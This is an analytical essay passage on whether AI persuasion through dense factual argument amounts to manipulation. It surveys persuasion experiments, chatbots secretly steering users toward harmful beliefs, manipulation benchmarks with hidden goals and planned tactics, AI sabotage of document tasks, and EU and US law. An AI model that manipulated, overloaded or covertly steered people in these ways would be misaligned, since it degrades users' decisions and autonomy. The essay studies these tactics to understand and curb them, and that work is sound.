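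The last of the four experiments measured behaviour instead of opinions. Compared with a control group, people who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more. The AI was told to explain what donations achieve, but the researchers didn't restrict the speed or length of its replies here, so the result doesn't show that the quantity of facts made the difference. They also cite earlier work in which conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

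### Learning from evidence or failing to keep up

One could read these results as a success for rational persuasion. People heard facts they hadn't known, and the more they heard, the more they changed their minds. Stories and moral appeals, which should work well on people who don't care about evidence, did worse. When the researchers restricted AI, participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how enjoyable it was and how well it understood them fell by 6 or 7. After a median of ten months, 1.9 points of AI's original 12.9-point effect remained, while the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

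AI may instead have persuaded people by making claims faster than they could assess them. The median conversation took 14 minutes. In an AI conversation of that length, 37 claims would leave about 23 seconds for each, including the time to read it and reply. Participants hardly noticed false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

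That evidence is weaker than it looks, because people can miss a false claim without being overloaded. Most people couldn't tell whether a single statistic about hospital waiting times was wrong, even with plenty of time to think about it. To show that the number of claims is the cause, researchers would have to find that people catch more errors when they receive fewer claims. Participants could also have spent several minutes on each message, since the platform ended a conversation only after four minutes of inactivity. But it also disabled copying and pasting, which made looking things up more tedious.

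How long the effects lasted counts somewhat against the overload reading but doesn't settle the matter. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that opinions people form without much scrutiny usually fade faster. If long, rapid messages had kept people from thinking of objections, AI's effect should have faded faster than the debaters' and canvassers'. Instead, about 14 per cent of AI's effect remained, compared with about 5 per cent of theirs, though both remaining effects were so small that the comparison is imprecise.

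Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade better, and say that their data can't separate them:

- Each claim may add a little to the case.
- A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing.
- People may treat a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

Changing one's mind because an AI has listed many claims is usually a mistake. Suppose it can find 37 claims for lowering the voting age and 37 against it. The number it lists in favour is then no evidence of which side is right, though any one of the claims might be. A listener who changes her mind because of what the claims say may still have reasoned well.

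Even then, she may end up with a worse view, like the gambler who saw the record of only one slot machine. Dense factual argument can mislead even people who keep up with all of it if nobody gives them the other side's facts.

This is also where the conversations differ most from the sale of the phone plan. The seller's forty pages include figures that would lose him the sale, so he needs his customer to miss them. An AI arguing for one side chooses nearly all its material to support that side, and it would persuade many readers even if they took in every word. Overload would help it mainly by hiding which claims were weak or false and by leaving people too busy to think of objections.

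### A test that could separate them

The experiments didn't vary the number of claims on its own. Restricting the AI changed its message length, reply speed and number of claims at once, and telling it to use facts probably changed which facts it used as well as how many. A better test would use the same facts throughout.

Researchers could start with 24 checked facts in favour of a policy, chosen so that people find them about equally convincing when they read each one alone. Each participant would see either all 24 or a random 4. Half of the participants would have 15 seconds for each fact, and the rest would have as long as they liked. Half of each timing group would also have a button next to each fact that opened a reliable source. The researchers would plant a few falsehoods among the facts, so that participants who checked the sources could find errors, and would correct the falsehoods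 at the end.

If people are responding to evidence, 24 true facts should persuade them about as well when they have time and a way to check the facts as when they don't. If overload is responsible, the advantage of 24 facts over 4 should shrink when people have time and can check. Overload should also make people who see 24 facts catch a smaller share of the planted falsehoods and do worse per fact on a quiz about what they read. The quiz matters because the existing experiments asked people how much they felt they had learned, not what they knew.

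Two more groups would help. One would hear that there are 24 arguments for the policy but see none of them, which would show how much the number alone persuades people. The other would get the best facts on both sides and plenty of time to consider them. This group's average opinion would be a rough standard for what well-informed people think about the policy, so the researchers could see whether 24 one-sided facts move people towards that opinion or past it.

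The test would have to be large. Suppose final ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and extra time reduces the advantage of 24 facts by 2 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that reduction at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 3,100 people in each of four groups, or 12,500 altogether. This is about a sixth of the number who took part in the 2025 experiments.

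### What scale adds

People worry about persuasive AI largely because one operator can use it on many people. The experiments measure what happens in single conversations, so any conclusion about whole populations is a projection.

The simplest argument from scale is that small effects add up. Suppose a campaign's chatbots talk to a million voters in an electorate of 30 million, and one conversation in a hundred switches a vote from one candidate to the other. Those 10,000 switched votes would change the margin by 20,000, or less than 0.1 per cent of the electorate, which would decide only a very close election. If the chatbots reached 15 million voters at the same rate, the margin would change by 1 per cent of the electorate, enough to decide more elections.

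So a great deal depends on how many people have these conversations. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Most of them presumably want help with something and wouldn't choose to spend 14 minutes discussing housing policy with a campaign's chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that such long conversations are hard to get outside a paid survey, and that differences in a message's reach usually matter more than differences in its persuasiveness. Rival campaigns could also use the same tools and partly cancel each other out.

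Persuading people at scale doesn't depend on dense argument, however. Even the restricted AI, which wrote short messages slowly, matched coached debaters, and a campaign could run ten thousand copies of a model, far more than the number of debaters it could hire. It wouldn't need the largest model either. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model, by generating at least twelve possible replies at each turn and sending the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive.

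That method also shows how overload might arise without anyone planning it. The researchers had asked only for persuasion, but across the freely available models they tested, the method raised persuasion by 2.3 points, added about one claim per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Unlike the phone seller, a developer who rewards a model for changing minds may never think about how much information people can handle. Klenk's definition would still count the result as manipulation, because nobody chose the method to reveal reasons. Gorin's 2018 definition, which requires a deliberate failure to track reasons, might not count it, at least until the developer notices the overload and carries on.

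A chatbot could also adjust the complexity of its messages to exceed each person's limits. It might notice that someone stops asking questions when a reply contains more than five figures, and then give her six. Personal information had only a small benefit in the 2025 experiments, where the models used people's opinions and backgrounds to choose what to say. The experiments didn't test tailoring the amount of material to a person's capacity to process it, so we can only guess how well this would work.

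Finally, messages that are harmless individually might overload people together. Suppose a city asks for comments on a plan for a new road, and its officials have 200 hours to read them. At six minutes each, they can read 2,000. An opponent of the road uses AI to write and send 10,000 comments, all different, accurate and polite, and the officials can no longer find the few from residents who know where the ground floods. If the opponent sent them to swamp the officials, the overload is deliberate. The officials would be just as badly off if 10,000 residents each used AI to send one comment, though nobody would have overloaded them on purpose. As with the pension adviser's true doubts, examining the comments one at a time would not reveal the problem.

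### Whether warnings relieve the load

A natural remedy is to tell people what an AI system is doing while it does it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested such an interface with 488 people in the United States. Each asked a chatbot for advice while it secretly tried to steer them towards a harmful belief, such as that high-risk investment is generally a good idea. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that it might be manipulative. From then on, these participants also saw a small tag under each manipulative reply naming the kind of pressure it used, and they could click the tag to read an explanation and the chatbot's likely hidden aim.

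The interface reduced people's average shift towards the belief the chatbot was promoting by 78 per cent, from 15.3 points to 3.3 on a 100-point scale. With the interface, people also thought the chatbot less ethical and its advice more biased.

In an earlier version, a panel beside the conversation listed every tactic and hidden aim so far, with definitions and quotations. Twelve people tried this version in interviews and rarely used the panel, and Smith and colleagues report that participants described the amount of information as overwhelming. The designers replaced the panel with the tags and a short summary that stays closed until someone opens it. A warning can therefore add to the load it is meant to relieve, and the simpler version seems to have worked partly because people could understand it at a glance.

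The result is less informative about dense factual argument, because the chatbot used at most one tactic per reply, from a list of emotional, social and cognitive ones. The interface also showed people the chatbot's hidden aims, so they could discount all its advice without examining any of it. This was the right response in the experiment, because the chatbot was always promoting something harmful, but it would lead people to reject good advice if the warning appeared there by mistake. Some people may also have reported less change because they were embarrassed to admit that a chatbot had swayed them after a warning. The experiment had no group that saw only a one-line notice, so we can't tell how much the tags and explanations added.

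A warning about the number of claims, like the phone seller's announcement that most people give up on his brochure, wouldn't help a listener work out which of the 37 to doubt. Warnings also don't seem to prompt much checking. Only 21 of the 1,927 messages from participants with the interface asked the chatbot for sources or proof. An interface that fact-checked every claim would give her another 37 verdicts to read. It would probably help more to pick out the two or three claims the argument depends on and say whether they are true.

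Any such interface also has to recognise manipulation. This one displayed the tactic that the chatbot had to record before writing each reply, so it didn't identify tactics itself. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human judges agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them.

A classifier that correctly identified manipulative language might still warn people about the wrong conversations. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions with a chatbot and measured how far their beliefs moved. They scored the conversations using methods from earlier research on detecting manipulation. Almost none of the scores were related to the size of the belief change, and the strongest correlation, for a general rating of persuasiveness, was only 0.14. A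 polite list of facts could easily pass such a detector and still change many people's minds.

Another option is to reduce the material instead of annotating it. Limiting length and speed in the 2026 experiments made AI less persuasive and gave people nothing extra to read. But participants also felt that they had learned less, which is a drawback if the facts are good. Such limits also would not help the officials with the road plan, because their 10,000 comments could all be short.

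## How AI developers and lawmakers define manipulation

A shop could replace its phone seller with a chatbot that answers every question about the two plans at great length and recommends plan B. Whether this is manipulation matters in practice, because some AI developers test their models for manipulation and some laws forbid it. Developers and lawmakers borrow from the philosophical definitions, often combining several.

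Definitions of manipulation often start with the idea of bypassing a person's reasoning. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defines it as influence that "bypasses" someone's rational capabilities, at least in the clearest cases. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes it as often covert influence that uses emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to get past deliberative scrutiny. Taken literally, neither description covers a chatbot that gives people too much to scrutinise. But *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* also mentions influence likely to "subvert or degrade" people's decision-making, which does cover such a chatbot.

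### A definition based on process

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use the same phrase in a definition on which Google DeepMind has since based its tests. They call an AI system's output manipulative if it

- is likely to convince users to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences;
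- does this by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts), or by misrepresenting information;
- is likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making.

This definition concerns how a system influences people, whatever the result. El-Sayed and colleagues observe that developers had mostly tried to prevent harmful outcomes, for instance by blocking content that encourages self-harm. But outcomes depend on the user. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one person but harm another who is already underweight. A developer can examine the process of influence before anyone acts on the advice. El-Sayed and colleagues also treat manipulation as a harm to people's autonomy, even when the result is good for them.

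Their definition is a version of the view that manipulation impairs reasoning. Although they quote Susser and colleagues' description of manipulation as intentional and covert, and Susser is a co-author, their definition requires neither intent nor covertness. An output counts as manipulative if it is likely to have certain effects.

The chatbot's long answers are likely to change what people buy and to make their decisions worse, but it is less clear that they exploit a bias or heuristic. A customer who gives up and follows the recommendation is using a mental shortcut, while one who compares all the plans and miscalculates has reached the limits of her attention. El-Sayed and colleagues come close to saying that overload is manipulation when they note that arguing in technical terms the audience can't understand is manipulation "masked as rational persuasion". By the same reasoning, forty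 pages that are each intelligible but that nobody can use together should also count. Their catalogue of tactics includes cherry-picking but not overload, and they warn against arranging information to distract people from what is most relevant.

### Testing a model on ten thousand people

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) used this approach to test Google's Gemini 3 Pro in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They define manipulation as influencing people's decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening their capacity to reason, which is close to the "bypass or subvert" view that Gorin rejects. Rational persuasion, by contrast, succeeds only if the evidence withstands people's scrutiny. The phone customer couldn't finish scrutinising Plan B, so the seller isn't rationally persuading her. He is manipulating her if exceeding someone's capacity to reason counts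 as weakening it.

The nine studies had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. In the finance studies, for example, people divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one option. The others discussed the choice with Gemini, which the researchers had given a hidden goal of promoting one option. They also told the model to use manipulative tactics with half of this group, and not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation with the other half. Everyone then gave a final view and had a chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

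Akbulut and colleagues measured how often the model used eight manipulative cues and, separately, how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. The cues were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning another group, raising doubts about people's surroundings, raising doubts about their own perception, false promises, social pressure and false urgency. In the policy studies, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained a cue when the researchers had asked it to manipulate people, compared with 8.8 per cent when they hadn't. The table shows what percentage of the people who initially opposed the promoted option switched sides.

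| Subject | Read cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In finance and public policy, telling the model to manipulate made little difference to how many people switched sides. Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, since people who received them tended to change their views less. People whom the model led to doubt outside sources tended to change their views more. These correlations are exploratory because Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct for the number they tested, but they are a reason not to judge a model's influence by counting its manipulative cues.

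The large effect in finance is hard to interpret. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may have let people engage more deeply with the technical details than the cards did. People may have learned more, or the details may have been too much for them. The study can't distinguish the two because it didn't measure how much information a conversation contained or how well people understood it. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes people whom good arguments convinced.

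None of the eight cues is overload, and the two kinds of doubt cover only part of induced struggle. If a chatbot told the phone customer that most people misjudge their data use, that might count as making her doubt her own abilities. The pension adviser's question about whether this is a good moment to sell probably wouldn't count, because it casts doubt on the decision, not on the client or his sources.

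Adding overload to the list would also be difficult. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to detect the cues. It was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples but only 57 per cent on a set chosen to include difficult ones. To detect overload, it would also have to judge how much a particular reader can handle.

### Fifteen strategies and a simulated user

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as strategic and covert influence that "interferes with, overrides, or bypasses" rational deliberation to serve the manipulator's goals. Overloading someone's deliberation fits this definition if influence counts as covert whenever the target doesn't know its purpose.

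The benchmark scores models on fifteen strategies, from fabricating facts to emotional blackmail and bluffing, but overload isn't one of them. "Obfuscation" means blurring concepts to play down a risk, or avoiding a clear conclusion for at least two turns in a row. "Dependency" includes deliberately prolonging the conversation. A chatbot that gave clear answers forty pages long might not meet either definition, though one that kept someone in doubt might meet both.

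Yue and colleagues tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, using GPT-4o both to play the user and to judge the conversations. This setup is badly suited to detecting overload because GPT-4o can take in much more text at once than a person can. GPT-5.4's replies were more than twice as long as the average for the other twelve models, but it wasn't among the four with the highest manipulation scores. Its replies may not have caused overload, but the benchmark probably wouldn't have detected it if they had.

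### Awareness or understanding

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts often define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding". If the definition mentioned only awareness, it would be the covert-influence account. Including understanding makes it broader, but how much broader depends on what people have to understand.

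If people have to understand how someone is influencing them, the phone seller manipulates his customer as long as she doesn't know why the brochure is so long. If he explained his method, he would stop manipulating her, even though she still couldn't compare the plans. If people have to understand the choice itself, he manipulates her even if he explains his method. But then an honest mortgage broker also manipulates his customers, since hardly any buyer fully understands a mortgage. The report acknowledges that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends.

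In an experiment summarised in the report, 108 people worked on realistic tasks involving 40,000-word documents in 30-minute sessions, and AI sabotage raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. Reading that much in half an hour would require a speed of more than 1,300 words a minute. People who can't read the documents in time have to rely on whoever tells them what they contain, much as the phone customer relies on the shop. The experiment had no human saboteurs for comparison, and it doesn't show how much of the effect was due to the length of the documents.

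### Whether an AI system can intend to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues require manipulation to be deliberate, and Yue and colleagues require it to be strategic. It is disputed whether an AI system can have intentions. Overload could also happen without anyone planning it, for example if a chatbot trained to maximise sales started giving longer answers because they sell more.

One response is to look for the intention in people. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* points out that developers may intend a system to manipulate. This approach works if the developers asked for long answers to confuse customers, but not if they didn't expect the long answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that training on human feedback may inadvertently reward models for manipulating users.

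Micah Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, discuss four aspects of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if changing their behaviour would increase its reward. Carroll and colleagues understand intent in terms of behaviour, so a system can count as intending to influence someone if it acts as though it were pursuing that incentive. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) applies incentives, intent and covertness to European law. It uses intent to distinguish systematic influence from chance behaviour, and treats covertness as how unaware people are of the specific ways a system is trying to change them.

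A tester could look for such a pattern in the phone shop's chatbot. Suppose it answers in 200 words when plan B suits the customer and in 1,500 words when plan A does. The tester then retrains it with the commission on plan A, and the pattern reverses. This would be strong evidence that the long answers serve to earn the commission, and the tester wouldn't have to decide whether the chatbot has a mind. The influence would be covert because no single customer could see the pattern.

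Yue and colleagues look for intent in what the model writes about its own plans. Each model wrote private reasoning before every reply, and the judge scored strategies that the model planned there and then carried out. But the researchers had given the model a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and asked how it would achieve the goal. The plans therefore show what a model does when set up to steer people, and are weak evidence that it would scheme unprompted.

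Accounts such as Klenk's, which require only indifference to whether an influence reveals reasons, avoid much of this difficulty because they can count a chatbot trained only to sell as manipulative whether or not it intends anything. But they also count a short, clear and accurate answer as manipulative if it happens to sell well. Carroll and colleagues' approach would not count that answer as manipulation if the customer could easily see what the chatbot was doing. Their approach is therefore better suited to a rule that carries penalties, though it requires far more testing.

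### The European AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits an AI system only if several conditions hold together:

- The system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- These have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
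- People therefore make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The wording about impairing an informed decision describes overload well. It reflects the view that manipulation makes reasoning worse, and it sets no minimum amount of deliberation. A chatbot could hide the one useful figure among hundreds of useless ones and so meet the condition of impairing an informed decision without saying anything false.

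Whether overload would count as a "purposefully manipulative" technique is less clear, because the Act doesn't define the phrase. The Act's preamble gives some support for counting it, since it includes techniques that people are aware of but still can't control or resist. A customer who knows that the shop uses long answers to wear people down may still be unable to find the right figures. The word "purposefully" suggests that someone must intend the manipulation, but under the preamble providers needn't intend significant harm. The European Commission went further in its guidelines of February 2025, accepting that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without its provider wanting it to. Overload that emerged by accident might therefore qualify.

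The requirement of significant harm would probably exclude the phone shop, where a light user loses $120 a year. A pension chatbot that kept a client in an expensive fund for 20 years would be a stronger case, because at $600 a year he would lose $12,000, not counting the returns he missed. The preamble mentions serious damage to people's financial interests.

Akbulut and colleagues deliberately count smaller harms than the Act does, partly because small individual losses can add up to a large social harm. If a million customers each lost $120, the total would be $120 million, even though each loss might not be significant. The Act's preamble also says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Complexity can therefore fall under Article 5(1)(a), but probably only when the stakes for individuals are high and someone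 can show that the complexity changed their decisions.

### Interfaces and unclear information

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act has no such threshold of harm. It bans online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users or "otherwise materially distorts or impairs" their ability to make free and informed decisions. Because of the word "otherwise", a regulator wouldn't have to decide whether overload is manipulation if it could show that the interface seriously impaired people's decisions.

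But the article applies only to online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, and excludes practices already covered by the EU's consumer and data protection rules. The phone shop's own chatbot would more naturally fall under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Under that directive, it is misleading for a trader to give important information in an "unclear, unintelligible, ambiguous or untimely" way if this is likely to change the average consumer's decision. Although this provision doesn't use the word "manipulation", it describes the forty pages more closely than anything in the newer laws.

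The United States has no general ban on manipulation, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In consumer finance, federal law also forbids abusive practices, including any practice that "materially interferes with the ability of a consumer to understand" a term of a product. If the shop sold loans instead of phone plans, that rule would fit the overload well. California's privacy law uses language closer to that of manipulation, defining a "dark pattern" as an interface with the substantial effect of "subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". The law doesn't recognise consent that a business obtains through one. Under the state's regulations, the designer's intent is relevant but not decisive.

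American cases about manipulative interfaces have mostly concerned sludge and misleading designs. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled people in its Prime service without their consent and made cancelling needlessly hard. Amazon internally called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic. The company settled in 2025 for $2.5 billion.

An older case, *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), is more relevant to the forty pages. A company had posted people small cheques with terms in fine print on the back, and those who cashed them unknowingly signed up for internet service. A federal appeals court held that an offer can mislead through its overall impression even if it contains truthful disclosures. The phone seller therefore couldn't defend himself just by showing that every page was accurate. But the regulator would still have to identify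 a misleading impression, and a confused customer may not have formed any definite impression.

Rules about interfaces also cover only some of the ways to influence people online. Zard (2024), in *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising*, criticizes some writers for focusing only on dark patterns and neglecting manipulation through targeted advertising. Interface rules could also miss some of a chatbot's influence, because a chatbot with a simple screen can still overload people with what it writes.

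### A right not to be manipulated

Sunstein has proposed a right not to be manipulated. He thinks the moral right is easier to defend than a general legal one, because a law against all manipulation would be vague and too broad. He would start by banning particular practices, especially those in which manipulation is a kind of theft. A reasonable candidate for such a ban would be deliberately hiding the price a customer will pay among pages she doesn't need.

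A broader rule could easily penalise honest detail. In *CogManip*, Yue and colleagues told the model DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and complete and to respect users' autonomy, and its obfuscation scores rose. They suggest that the increase may reflect caution rather than harmful manipulation. A company that expected penalties based on such scores might tell its chatbot to sound more certain or to leave out true information that users need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that measures against manipulation will probably curtail beneficial educational and commercial uses of AI.

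In the United States, a broad rule might also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The legal scholar Helen Norton (2021), in *Manipulation and the First Amendment*, replies that governments can regulate some manipulation without violating it. Courts protect commercial speech largely because it is useful to listeners, and they don't protect commercial speech that misleads listeners. Norton argues that manipulative commercial speech can harm listeners' interests in a similar way, so the law can treat it the same way. She also argues that some rules about online interfaces regulate conduct rather than speech.

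This is a good reply when a seller is dealing with a customer. It helps much less against a campaign chatbot that floods voters with facts, because political speech has far stronger protection and few people would trust a government to decide how many arguments are too many. It also gives a regulator no way to distinguish a seller who wants to confuse people from one who is just being thorough.

For that problem, requiring clear information may work better than banning complexity. A rule could make the phone shop state at the top of any offer what each plan would cost at the customer's usual level of use. The shop could still hand out all forty pages, and nobody would have to prove why it did so. American courts generally accept rules that require sellers to disclose plain facts about a product's price. Such a rule would help less with the pension adviser, because his client may already know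 the charges and still be waiting for an answer to the latest doubt.
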